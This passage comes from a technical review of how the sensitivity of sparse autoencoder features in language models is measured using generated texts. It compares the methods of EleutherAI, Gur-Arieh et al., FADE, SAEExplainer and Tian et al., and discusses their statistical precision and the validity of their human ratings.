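For some features, missing context can't explain a generation score of zero. EleutherAI looked for features whose stronger activations fell on at most 20 distinct tokens, then placed each of those tokens among 19 random ones to see whether the feature still fired. A substantial share of the features in GPT-2's early layers passed this test. If one of these features scores zero, the most likely explanation is that the generated texts don't contain its tokens.

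The group's follow-up paper, by Paulo and colleagues, introduced five other scores. None of them tests a description on texts written from it.

### How a broad or narrow description distorts the score

EleutherAI uses a version of the earlier "don't stop" example, a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that it does so every time and never fires on anything else. Its generation score still depends on how somebody has described it and on what the generator happens to write:

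| Description | Invented set of 10 texts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | Three with "don't stop" or "won't stop", seven about bus stops and stop signs | 0.3 |
| The word "stop" | Ten with "don't stop" | 1.0 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | Ten with "don't stop" | 1.0 |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | Five of each | 1.0 |

In the first row, a faultless feature looks unreliable because its description is too broad. In the second, the same broad description gets a perfect score because the generator wrote only one kind of sentence. EleutherAI warns that a generator might write only "don't stop" and never "won't stop".

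The narrow description in the third row always does well. It would do just as well if the feature were faulty and missed every "won't stop", because no test text would contain those words, so a narrow description can hide misses as well as firings.

### Adding texts that should leave the feature silent

A feature that fires on almost everything would also get a high generation score. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, therefore compare two sets of texts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. Each sentence counts as its highest activation on any token, and the description passes if the first set has the higher mean:

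$$\bar{m}_{\text{activating}} > \bar{m}_{\text{neutral}}$$

This is a low bar. If an SAE feature is silent on the neutral sentences, a single weak firing on one of the other five is enough. A feature that fires on a proportion $s$ of matching sentences passes with probability

$$1 - (1 - s)^5$$

so a sensitivity of only 0.2 gives a 67% chance of passing. A failure is more informative, since it usually means that the feature did not fire on any of the five sentences.

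Even so, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that only 46% of 1,080 SAE features from three models passed. They used descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their descriptions. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 86% of descriptions based on activating examples passed, but that doesn't show that neurons are more reliable. A neuron has some activation on nearly every token, so even an irrelevant description would pass about half the time. An SAE feature that doesn't activate on any of the ten sentences fails, because the activations being compared are both zero and a tie doesn't count as a pass.

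The paper mainly aims to describe features by their effects on a model's output. One method, VocabProj, multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, then lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. Another, TokenChange, raises the feature's activation and lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model turns either list into a description. To test the description, the researchers amplify the feature while the model being studied writes texts. A judge model then uses the description to pick out those texts from three sets. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time.

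A description can be right about a feature's output and still lead to test texts that don't activate the feature. The paper's example is a feature that fires on text about business competition but makes the model write about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Sentences about battles might not activate it. For SAE features from the feed-forward layers of Llama 3.1 8B, 20% of VocabProj descriptions passed the test with written sentences, compared with 56% of descriptions based on activating examples. On the output test, the two kinds passed at similar rates, 48% and 50%.

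The same researchers also tried to activate "dead" features, which never fire on a given corpus. They took 1,850 such features from Gemma 2 2B and tested each on about 1,600 inputs, which were sentences written by Gemini and strings of tokens from the output-based methods. At least one input activated 62% of the features trained on the residual stream, the running total that passes between layers, but only 9% of those trained on feed-forward layers. Most of the successes came from a start-of-text marker followed by a single token, and Gemini's sentences activated only 12% of the features that fired. Because each feature was tested on so many inputs, a success shows only that the feature can fire and doesn't confirm its description.

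Puri and colleagues prefer ordinary sentences to written neutral ones in *FADE*. They worry that asking a model to avoid a concept will bias what it writes, much as people told not to think about pink elephants think about them. Their clarity score compares the activation $a_c$ on a generated text with the activation $a_n$ on a sentence from the dataset, over all possible pairs:

$$\text{clarity} = \left| 2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1 \right|$$

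As written, this formula gives a perfect score of 1 to a feature that never fires, because $P(a_c > a_n)$ is zero. The usual fix is to count a tie as half a win, which gives that feature a clarity of 0. If a feature never fires on the ordinary sentences, its clarity is then the share of generated texts on which it fires. Clarity is therefore close to a generation score, with a penalty for features that fire everywhere.

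For Gemma Scope features, average clarity was 0.57 in an SAE with 16,000 features and 0.46 in one with 65,000. These averages are not comparable with the pass rates of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, partly because the generators had nearly opposite instructions. Gemini was told to use the words of the description and interpret it literally. The generator in *FADE* was told to write texts that vary in style and context and need not state the concept explicitly. A feature for one particular word could easily pass Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test and do badly on the one in *FADE*.

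### Training a model to write descriptions that make features fire

Generated texts can also provide feedback for training a model to write descriptions. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write a description directly from a feature's direction. The model proposes six descriptions, and a generator writes four texts from each. A description's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its four texts. Further training then teaches the model to prefer the highest-scoring description to a lower-scoring one.

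The researchers tested the result on 300 new features per layer. They used the paired test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues and a strict form of generation scoring, in which a text counts only if its activation exceeds half of the highest value recorded on Neuronpedia. The table compares SAEExplainer's descriptions with Neuronpedia's default ones:

| Model and layer | Paired test: Neuronpedia | Paired test: SAEExplainer | Strict generation score: Neuronpedia | Strict generation score: SAEExplainer |
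|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 49% | 68% | 34% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 63% | 77% | 21% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 38% | 51% | 16% | 27% |

SAEExplainer's advantage was smaller against descriptions by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. At layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, both models scored 86% on the paired test, while SAEExplainer scored 84%.

One feature from that layer shows where the gains come from. Neuronpedia describes it as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence written from this description, about a button in an HTML page, gave an activation of 0. SAEExplainer's description names the Dart programming language, its core library and several of its terms. A sentence written from that description reached 135.54, above the feature's highest activation recorded on Neuronpedia, 80.589.

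This is good evidence that the feature responds to Dart. But the winning sentence uses five Dart terms in about 20 words, which real programmers would rarely do. It shows how strongly the feature can fire, but not how often it fires on ordinary Dart code.

Choosing descriptions by their highest activation may also make them too narrow. As He and colleagues increased the number of candidate descriptions from two to ten, the strict generation score rose, but the descriptions became worse at predicting the feature's effect on the output. The researchers say that selecting for activation narrows a description's meaning.

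In their human test, three people used the descriptions to judge which of two similar texts had made a feature fire. On average, they were right on 43.7 of 50 features with SAEExplainer's descriptions and 31 with Neuronpedia's. Guessing would give 25. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the firing texts were all high-activation examples, which a narrow description is most likely to fit.

### Why narrow descriptions score well

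The label tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that this is a general weakness of scores based on generated text. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of units, real and idealised, both when they narrowed a concept by removing labels and when they broadened it by adding false ones. They tested 18 metrics, including these:

| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Fails to detect narrow descriptions | Precision, mean activation difference, inverse AUC |
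| Fails to detect broad descriptions | Recall, AUC, correlation on top-and-random samples |
| Fails both tests | Accuracy, Spearman (rank) correlation |
| Passes both tests | F1, intersection over union, correlation on the whole dataset, cosine similarity, AUPRC |

(AUC is the chance that a positive case ranks above a negative one. The ordinary version uses the description to rank the texts on which the unit fires, and the inverse version uses the unit's activations to rank the texts that fit the description. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve.)

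All generation-based scores belong in the first row. Generation scoring measures precision in Huang and colleagues' sense. The paired test checks whether the mean activation difference is above zero, and clarity is a rescaled inverse AUC. When Oikarinen and colleagues removed half of the labels from real units, the mean activation difference fell for only 60% of the units and inverse AUC for 53%. When they added false labels, both metrics fell for over 99% of the units.

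The reason is that most concepts are rare. Suppose a feature perfectly tracks a concept found in 1% of ordinary sentences, but its description covers only half of that concept. The generator writes about that half, and the feature fires every time. The other half appears in only about 0.5% of the ordinary sentences used for comparison. Even if the feature fires just as strongly on those, clarity falls only from 1 to about 0.995. In the paired test, it wouldn't fall at all, because the neutral sentences have to be "completely unrelated" to the description.

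The paired test can also miss broad descriptions, because it requires the feature to fire only once. The broad description of the "stop" feature would pass if one of the five sentences contained "don't stop".

Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a score that tolerates missing labels is useful when the test texts are generated, because nobody has checked the ordinary sentences for the concept and a few unlabelled examples shouldn't ruin a good description's score. They recommend combining such a score with a measure of recall on real text, as Huang and colleagues did for neurons.

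### A poor description or a poor feature

Even a score that detects both broad and narrow descriptions would not isolate a feature's sensitivity. Suppose that a feature tracks some concept $C$ and fires only on texts that contain it. For a description $D$,

$$P(\text{fires} \mid \text{written from } D) = P(C \text{ present} \mid \text{written from } D) \times P(\text{fires} \mid C \text{ present, written from } D)$$

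The first factor depends on the description and the generator. The second is the feature's sensitivity on the kind of text the generator writes. A score of 0.4 could come from a perfect feature whose concept appears in only 40% of the texts, or from a perfect description of a feature that misses 60% of the texts containing its concept.

Both causes EleutherAI suggests for its silent features would lower the first factor. He et al. likewise say that if a description consistently fails to make its feature fire, the description must be too broad, incomplete or hallucinated. But a feature with low sensitivity would produce the same failures.

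The same feature can score very differently when its description is rewritten. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test, the pass rate for one group of GPT-2 features rose from 44% to 60% when the model that wrote the descriptions received evidence about each feature's output as well as activating examples. Puri and colleagues' descriptions of Gemma Scope features had an average clarity of 0.57, compared with 0.43 for Neuronpedia's. One of SAEExplainer's features went from a generation score of 0 to 1.0 over three stages of training, as its description changed from "naval ships and their specifications" to shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy.

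A narrower description can raise a feature's scores even if the feature is unreliable, so the rise doesn't show that the first description was wrong and the feature was fine. If the feature were a poor detector of naval ships in general, and fired only when a text was about building ships for the Royal Navy, its scores would rise in the same way, because the narrower description stops the generator from writing the texts that the feature misses. A longer description can also raise the score by giving the generator more words to use, one of which may activate the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this as one reason some of their longer descriptions did better.

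Comparing scores on generated and real text also doesn't show whether the description or the feature is at fault. One feature in *FADE* fires on the phrase "under someone's belt" but is described only as "belt". It had low clarity because generated sentences about belts did not activate it, but it scored well on real text. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE features with this pattern and attribute it to imprecise descriptions. That explanation is clearly right for "belt". However, they chose many of the real sentences because the feature fired strongly on them, so a feature that missed most of its concept could show the same pattern.

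The wider SAE's lower clarity also has two possible explanations. Puri and colleagues think that wider SAEs split concepts more finely, which makes their features harder to describe. Clarity would also fall if features in wider SAEs missed more of the relevant text. A test that relies on the description can't separate these explanations, so Tian and colleagues have the generator work from a feature's activating examples instead.

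## Texts written from a feature's activating examples (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025)

Tian and colleagues define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to its activating examples. To estimate this, they show a language model 15 passages on which the feature fires, ask it to write more like them, and compute the share of the new passages on which the feature fires. EleutherAI's generation score is also a share of generated texts, but the model writing them sees only a description of the feature. Anthropic's definition of sensitivity requires somebody to name a concept first.

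### Collecting the examples

The researchers run 2 million tokens of text through the language model and its SAE, in sequences of 128 tokens. Each candidate passage for a feature consists of a token on which the feature fires and the 10 tokens on either side. For each feature, they keep the 10 passages with the strongest activations and sample 5 from the rest, favoring stronger activations.

This follows the procedure that Karvonen and colleagues use in SAEBench to collect examples for descriptions. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* explains the sampling. SAEBench first sets aside every activation at least as strong as the weakest of the top examples. From the remaining set $R$, it picks position $i$, where the activation is $a_i$, with probability

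$$P(i) = \frac{a_i}{\sum_{j \in R} a_j}$$

Suppose that $R$ contains 900 activations of 1 and 100 activations of 5. The stronger activations make up 10% of the set, but each draw has a 36% chance of picking one. Since 10 of the 15 examples are already the strongest available, the generator is given mostly strong firings. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from the strongest examples fail on weaker firings, and a generator that imitates such examples may have the same bias. A feature that fires reliably on its clearest cases but erratically on the rest could then get a high score.

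### What the generator has to do

GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, receives the 15 examples with the firing tokens in double curly braces. The researchers tell it that the feature fires on individual words and can depend only on the words before them. They ask it to keep whatever all the examples have in common and to vary only what varies among them. If the examples share a topic but differ in tone, the new texts should do the same. As a set, the new texts should be "neither more diverse nor more uniform" than the examples. The researchers also tell the model that the pattern may lie in grammar, names, punctuation or line breaks.

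These instructions partly conflict with another part of the prompt, which asks for texts that "strongly activate" the feature. Some of the examples activate it only weakly, so texts that imitate them faithfully should also include some weak cases.

The generator puts braces around the target tokens, the words where it predicts the feature will fire. It writes all the texts in a single query, because the researchers found that separate queries gave less varied results. They report using 10 texts per feature, although the prompt in their appendix asks for 11. The full-size GPT-4.1 wrote comparable texts, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano performed poorly on the task.

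The appendix includes a feature that fires on the word "resource" in writing about software. Here are some of its activating examples and some of the generated texts:

| | Activating examples | Generated texts |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A C function with the parameter "const char* **resource**" | A C function that loads the path of a **resource** |
| Question | "What is the Java equivalent of JavaScript's **resource** folder?" | "How to configure the **resource** directory in a Python Flask application?" |
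| Prose | "since the check isn't so **resource** intensive" | "avoid heavy computation in the **resource** allocation phase" |

The generated texts stay within the range of the examples. None of these three is about natural resources or a human resources department, though a generator given only the description "the word 'resource'" might well have written about those. But one line of generated code contains the name "free resourceMemory", and C does not allow spaces in names. The generator seems to have copied the space from the examples, where it is part of the token for "resource".

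The last step is to run the 10 texts through the language model and its SAE. Suppose the feature fires on eight of them, and the other two are prose warnings about resource allocation. Its sensitivity score is then 0.8.

### What counts as firing

If $x_1, \dots, x_{10}$ are the generated texts and $f_j(t)$ is the activation of feature $j$ at token $t$, the score is

$$\hat{s}_j = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{k=1}^{10} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\max_{t \in x_k} f_j(t) > 0\right]$$

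The bracket equals 1 if the feature fires on at least one token of the text and 0 otherwise. Tian and colleagues define the score per text and don't state that the feature must fire on the target token, so a feature that missed the target but fired on another token would still get a 1.

Accidental passes should be rare for most features. A feature that fired at random on one token in ten thousand, the average rate in the million-feature Gemma Scope SAE, would fire somewhere in a 20-token text only 0.2% of the time. But a feature that fired at random on 1% of tokens would pass 18% of the time, so checking the target token as well would be safer for very common features.

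The score also doesn't measure how strongly the feature fires, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The stricter threshold that He and colleagues use, half of a feature's recorded maximum, would be a poor fit because some of the activating examples might not meet it. If one of the 15 examples activates a feature at a tenth of its maximum, a text that resembles it should not have to activate the feature more strongly than that.

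### Why the generator sees no description

In preliminary experiments, Tian and colleagues gave the generator an automated description of the feature as well as the examples. The resulting texts were less likely to make the feature fire than texts written from the examples alone. After reading some of these texts, the researchers concluded that the descriptions were sometimes too general or imprecise.

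This fits the earlier "stop" example. A generator given 15 examples can detect that "don't" or "won't" always comes before "stop", but adding the description "the word 'stop'" may still lead it to write about bus stops.

However, a higher firing rate does not by itself make a better test, because a generator that copied its examples word for word would get the highest rate and test almost nothing. The preliminary result supports leaving out the description only if the texts written without one are also new and varied, which the researchers checked separately.

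Tian, Tian and Hu say their method measures sensitivity "as if we had a perfect explanation", meaning one precise enough to produce texts that people can't tell apart from the real examples, but no broader. This is a reasonable goal, and the method avoids the errors that a poor description introduces.

The generator still has to infer what the examples have in common. If GPT-4.1-mini wrongly infers that the "resource" feature responds to any technical noun, it will write unsuitable texts whether or not it writes down that interpretation. A researcher could spot the mistake in a written description, but without one, somebody has to read the generated texts to find it.

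The text after the firing token could also mislead the generator. In "resource folder", a model that reads from left to right processes "resource" before "folder", so a feature that fires on "resource" can't be responding directly to "folder". The generator is given both words and may treat "folder" as an essential part of the pattern. The researchers' reminder that only earlier words matter should help with this.

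A bigger limitation is that the examples determine which misses the test can find. Suppose the feature for harmful requests in the paper's introduction fires only on requests about explosives. All 15 examples would then be about explosives. A generator that followed its instructions would write 10 more requests about explosives, and the feature could score 1.0. That score would be accurate for a detector of requests about explosives, but a researcher who had seen the feature fire on a few of them and named it "harmful requests" would get no warning that it misses most other harmful requests.

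If the feature fired on a subset of harmful requests with no visible pattern, its examples would cover explosives, fraud, stalking and so on, and the generator would write about a similar mixture. Many of the new requests would fail to make the feature fire, so the score would be low. The method therefore detects misses that look arbitrary to someone who has read the examples, but a gap with a recognisable boundary only makes the feature look narrower. Anthropic's brain sciences feature, which missed the passage on axon growth, may have such a gap.

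### Which features the researchers exclude

Tian and colleagues test a feature only if the 2 million tokens contain at least 15 examples that activate it. With only two or three examples, a generator couldn't easily distinguish a shared trait from a coincidence. If all three examples came from recipes, the feature might fire on recipes in general, or only on a word that happened to appear in all three.

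Requiring 15 firings tends to exclude rare features. If a feature fires at random once in 100,000 tokens, the sample will contain about 20 firings on average, and the feature has roughly a 90% chance of reaching 15. For a feature that fires once in 200,000 tokens, the chance falls to about 8%. The researchers acknowledge that they may be missing important rare features, and suggest studying less frequent ones in future.

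They could find more examples by searching more text. This search needs no ratings, unlike Anthropic's filtering, and one pass through the corpus collects examples for every feature in the SAE.

The other filter addresses context missing from the shortened examples. When the researchers collect examples, the language model processes sequences of 128 tokens, so a firing may depend on something much earlier in the passage. For instance, a feature might fire on a surname only if the full name appeared 50 tokens earlier. If the shortened example included the surname but not the full name, the generator would lack the context needed to write texts that make the feature fire. The feature would then appear to have poor sensitivity even though it worked correctly.

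To prevent this, Tian and colleagues run the shortened examples through the model again and keep a feature only if it still fires on at least 90% of them. With 15 examples, that means at least 14. They added this check after noticing that some of the example texts published with SAEBench did not reliably make their own features fire, probably because of the shortening.

Across 112 SAEs from SAEBench, the filter raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. Some of that rise must come from removing features that need a long context, but the filter may also remove unreliable features. For example, a feature's activations on relevant text might be barely above its threshold. Removing the earlier part of a passage changes the model's activation vectors slightly, which could stop the feature from firing on several of its own examples even though the relevant words are still there. Most people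 would call that feature unreliable, but the filter would exclude it from the test.

Features that pass the filter may also lack the context they need to fire in some generated texts. They can usually fire with 10 earlier tokens, but in around 30% of generated texts the first target token has five or fewer tokens before it. The researchers also note that the filter may favour simpler features, because it excludes those that track something over a long passage. The high scores after filtering therefore apply to fairly common features that need little context, which make up a smaller share of the features in wider SAEs.

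### How precise a score from 10 texts is

A standard way to show the uncertainty in a single feature's score is the Wilson interval, a range of true firing rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ texts:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a 95% interval, $z$ is 1.96. If a feature fires on 2 of 10 texts, the interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.51, so the feature might miss almost all such texts or fire on about half of them.

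| Texts on which the feature fires | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.0 | 0.00 to 0.28 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.06 to 0.51 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.72 to 1.00 |

A feature that misses a quarter of such texts could still get a perfect score. With 100 texts, a score of 0.2 would have an interval of about 0.13 to 0.29.

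This matters most when researchers test many features and pick the worst. If 1,000 features all had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 33 would score 0.5 or less by chance, and about 107 would get a perfect score. Almost none would score 0.2 or less, so very low scores are much harder to explain by chance than middling ones.

The Wilson interval assumes that the 10 results are independent, but texts from one query may not be. If the generator infers the wrong pattern from the examples, the mistake can affect all 10 texts. The generator may also reuse phrases across texts. Tian and colleagues compared pairs of texts for the same feature, using the words leading up to and including the firing or target token. They found a shared run of at least two tokens in 27.9% of pairs of generated texts and 18.0% of pairs of activating examples.

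If $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for any two texts from the same query, then $n$ texts carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The study doesn't report $\rho$. Even a modest value of 0.1 would reduce 10 texts to the equivalent of about five, and the interval for a score of 0.2 would widen to roughly 0.04 to 0.62.

The correlation could instead make the score vary less than it would with 10 independently drawn texts, because the generator has to avoid repeating itself and may spread its 10 texts across the different kinds of example. Running the query several times for the same feature would show how much the scores vary.

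An average over many features is far more precise than a single feature's score. If 500 features each have a true sensitivity of 0.8, and their results are independent, the standard error of their average score is only about 0.006. This is enough to detect small differences between SAEs, provided that the generator's mistakes affect both SAEs equally. If the generator imitates rare or technical patterns less accurately, an SAE with more features for those patterns would have a lower average, and testing more features would not correct for this.

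## How the 2025 study checked its generated texts

Testing more texts makes a sensitivity score more precise, but it doesn't correct for unsuitable texts. Tian and colleagues had people compare the generated texts that failed to activate a feature with real examples that did. They also measured how much wording the texts shared, and checked whether some target tokens came too early in the text to have the preceding context the feature requires.

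### The blinded rating

Raters judged 102 texts, each shown next to several activating examples of one feature. They could call the text "indistinguishable" from the examples, "closely related", "weakly related" or "unrelated". The texts were of three kinds, and the raters did not know which kind they were looking at:

| Kind of text | Number | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for the feature, which did not fire | 62 | 79% indistinguishable, one text unrelated |
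| Another real activating example of the feature | 24 | 83% indistinguishable, 96% at least closely related |
| Generated for a different, random feature | 16 | All weakly related or unrelated |

Tian and colleagues say this confirms that low scores come from poor sensitivity, not poor generation. The ratings do rule out the crudest kind of poor generation, where the text is off the subject. The 79% is 49 of 62 texts, with a Wilson interval of 67% to 87%, so these raters would probably accept at least two thirds of such failures as genuine.

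Near misses, texts that resemble the examples but lack one thing the feature needs, are harder to rule out. The texts made for random features were easy to reject because they usually had nothing to do with the examples, and the raters had no near misses as controls. If the generator wrote "never stop" for the earlier feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", a rater might accept the text even though the feature should not fire on it. Including a few deliberate near misses would have shown how often raters notice them.

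The raters also did not see any generated texts on which the feature fired. If they had called 95% of those indistinguishable, the 79% for texts on which it failed to fire would look worse, because it would suggest that weaker texts were more likely to fail.

At least one rater was on the research team. According to the paper's list of contributions, Katherine Tian helped annotate the data and analysed the variety of the generated texts. Someone who has read many of these texts may recognise their style even when the labels are hidden. The good results on both sets of controls suggest that the raters were careful, but those results wouldn't reveal a slight bias towards answering "indistinguishable" in doubtful cases.

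For this check, the study used only features with an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.9. The researchers wanted to check the cases where a low sensitivity score is most surprising. Such features are also easier for people to judge, and probably easier for the generator too. In the million-feature Gemma Scope SAE that the study examines most closely, 1,347 of the 2,061 tested features reach 0.9. The ratings therefore provide little evidence about failures among the remaining third, where the generator is more likely to have misread the pattern.

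### How much a four-point gap shows

The failed texts got the top rating nearly as often as the real examples, but the samples are small. The usual 95% margin for a difference between two proportions is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.83 \times 0.17}{24} + \frac{0.79 \times 0.21}{62}} \approx 0.18$$

Real examples got the top rating 4 percentage points more often than failed texts, plus or minus 18 points. The true rate for real examples might therefore be 22 points higher than for failed texts, or 14 points lower.

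This formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which an average is approximately normally distributed once the sample is large enough. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the resulting margins are too narrow for small samples. In their simulations of a single proportion, 95% intervals from 100 data points contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For differences, they mention a better method by Newcombe, which combines the Wilson intervals of the two proportions. Here it gives a range from 17 points in favour of the failed texts to 20 points in favour of the real ones, so the choice of formula makes little difference.

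A bigger worry is that the ratings may not be independent. Several of the 62 texts could belong to the same feature, so one generator error could spoil all of them. One rater's habits could also affect many ratings. The paper doesn't give the number of features or raters, so the true margin is probably wider than 18 points by an unknown amount.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the 24 real examples, so the margin would be about 15 points even with an unlimited number of generated texts. Reducing it to 5 points would take roughly 470 texts of each kind.

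### What invalid texts would do to a score

About a fifth of the failed texts were rated below "indistinguishable". On a pessimistic reading, all of these were invalid. If a feature fires on 5 of its 10 texts, one of the five failures would then be invalid. Removing it would raise the feature's score from 0.50 to 0.56 (5 of 9).

More generally, if $s$ is the measured score and $v$ is the share of failures that are invalid, the corrected score is

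$$s' = \frac{s}{1 - v(1 - s)}$$

| Measured score | Corrected, if 20% of failures are invalid | Corrected, if 50% are invalid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Low scores stay low even if half of the failures are invalid. (The formula assumes that the texts on which the feature fired were all valid. Removing any that weren't would pull the score back down.)

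A fifth may be too pessimistic. The real examples are valid by definition, and 17% of them also missed the top rating. If raters give the top rating to 83% of valid texts and to a share $f$ of invalid ones, then

$$\text{valid share of failures} = \frac{0.790 - f}{0.833 - f}$$

If raters never mistake an invalid text for a valid one ($f = 0$), about 5% of the failures are invalid. That share rises to 13% if they make this mistake with half of the invalid texts, and to 32% if they make it with 70%. Nobody knows $f$ for near misses, because the raters were never deliberately shown any. The two ratings also have sampling error, so these estimates give only a rough idea of what is possible.

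The correction suits averages over many features better than individual scores, because the invalid texts may be concentrated in a few features. The 13 failed texts that missed the top rating could come from 13 features or from three. If a feature's pattern was misread, its score could be zero and the correction it needs could be any size. A low score for a single feature is safer to rely on after reading its ten texts.

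### Copying and repetition

A text can also be too close to the examples to be a useful test. Tian and colleagues checked for copying by measuring the longest common substring, the longest unbroken run of tokens that two texts share. They counted only runs that end on a firing or target token.

| Pair of texts for the same feature | Share 2 or more tokens | Share 5 or more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Two activating examples | 18.0% | 3.7% |
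| One generated text, one activating example | 20.8% | 3.1% |
| Two generated texts | 27.9% | 4.3% |

Generated texts share short phrases with the examples slightly more often than the examples share them with each other, but they share long runs of words slightly less often. The researchers conclude that the generator avoids copying long passages.

That seems right for copying on a large scale, but an average over pairs is not very sensitive to occasional copying. Each generated text has 15 examples to copy from, and copying one of them produces only one long match in 15 pairs. If every generated text reproduced one example and otherwise overlapped at the normal rate, the figure would be about 10%. If one text in twenty did so, the figure would be 4.0% instead of 3.7%, which would be easy to overlook. A more informative measure would be the longest run each generated text shares with any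 of its examples. Still, copying pushes scores up, so it can't explain why some features score badly.

Generated texts can also repeat one another, and ten versions of one sentence amount to a single test, even if that sentence is new. Pairs of generated texts overlap more than pairs of real examples at both lengths, though the researchers call the difference modest. They attribute it to the generator's tendency to use common words and short phrases.

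Some of the overlap is also legitimate. Any two good test texts for the "don't stop" feature will share at least two tokens, because the feature fires only when both words are present.

Word overlap is a weak measure of variety in meaning. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, give two sets of answers to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One set includes "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful", which vary in wording but hardly in meaning. The other includes answers with different meanings, such as "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?"

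They had crowd workers write sets of both kinds, always with varied wording, and tested whether various measures could distinguish them. Measures based on shared runs of words did poorly. Language models trained to judge sentence similarity did better, and people did much better than any automatic measure. They didn't test the longest common substring, but it has the same weakness because it compares only the words. More recently, *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) also found little agreement between measures of wording and measures of meaning.

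The same thing could happen with test texts for a feature. Tian and colleagues illustrate their method with a feature for "watermelon", whose texts mention a $600 fruit, a sorbet recipe and Oklahoma's state vegetable. A generator could write ten sorbet recipes that share no long phrase and so pass the overlap check, but the score would then measure only how reliably the feature fires on recipes. As in Anthropic's example of popular and academic neuroscience, the score could be too high or too low, depending on whether the feature fires more or less reliably on recipes than on other texts about watermelon.

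The human rating wouldn't catch this either, because the raters judged texts one at a time and each of the ten recipes might look just like one of the real examples. Raters would have to see all ten together to notice the problem. This seems feasible, because Tevet and Berant found in pilot tests that people struggle to judge the variety of a set only when it has more than ten items.

A cheaper option is to score the similarity in meaning of every pair of texts with a language model, and take the average. Tevet and Berant turn any similarity measure into a diversity measure this way. For a set $S$ of texts,

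$$\text{diversity}(S) = -\frac{1}{\binom{|S|}{2}} \sum_{i > j} \text{sim}(s_i, s_j)$$

Ten texts form 45 pairs. If the generated texts for a feature were much less diverse than ten of its activating examples, the generator would have covered only part of what the feature responds to.

### Target tokens with too little text before them

While reading generated texts that had failed, Tian and colleagues noticed that the target sometimes came very early. Roughly 30% of the texts have five or fewer tokens before the target, and 1.5% of all the texts open with it. Most texts with early targets still made the feature fire, but they failed more often than texts with later targets.

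The language models in the study read from left to right, so a feature has little context to respond to when the target token comes early in a text. If a test text for the earlier "resource" feature begins "Resource folders in a Python app", the model processes "Resource" before any sign that the text is about software. The feature may well not fire, and it would behave the same way on a real text with that opening. Activating examples, by contrast, normally have ten tokens before the firing token.

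A human rater reads the whole text, including "Python", and may rate it indistinguishable from the examples. Some of the 49 failures that received the top rating could therefore be unfair tests. Showing the raters only the text up to the target token would have avoided this.

Some features depend on a word or two of context. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, tested a Gemma Scope feature on all of the nearly 256,000 ordinary tokens in Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary, placing each one directly after the marker that starts a text. The feature didn't fire on any of them. When they put the word "Despite" between the marker and the token, it fired on 39, including "soundness" and "flawless". If the generator began a text with "flawless", this feature would fail the test because one earlier word was missing.

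Features like this one are not rare. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that 24% of the features in one GPT-2 SAE do not fire on any single token. A minority do not fire on any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. A target with five tokens before it is the last token of a six-token sequence. Tian and colleagues' truncation filter would not exclude a feature that needs seven or eight earlier tokens.

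The start of a text may pose another problem. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, describe "massive activations", extremely large values in a few dimensions of the activation vector at a few positions. In some models they occur mainly at the first position, where a feature that normally fires on a word might misfire, whatever the word is. Tian and colleagues don't discuss this. It would matter for at most the 1.5% of texts that open with the target token, and probably for fewer, since a start marker, if there is one, takes the first position itself.

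The researchers consider the position problem a slight limitation, which is reasonable for averages. If three of a feature's ten texts failed because the target came too early, an otherwise perfect feature would still score 0.7. The effect on individual features can be much larger, because the generator may start all ten texts with the target. In the million-feature SAE, eight features had a sensitivity of zero despite an auto-interpretability score above 0.9. Tian and colleagues say three of them may have scored low because their generated texts begin immediately with the target. This matters because readers would pick out these eight features as the most striking failures.

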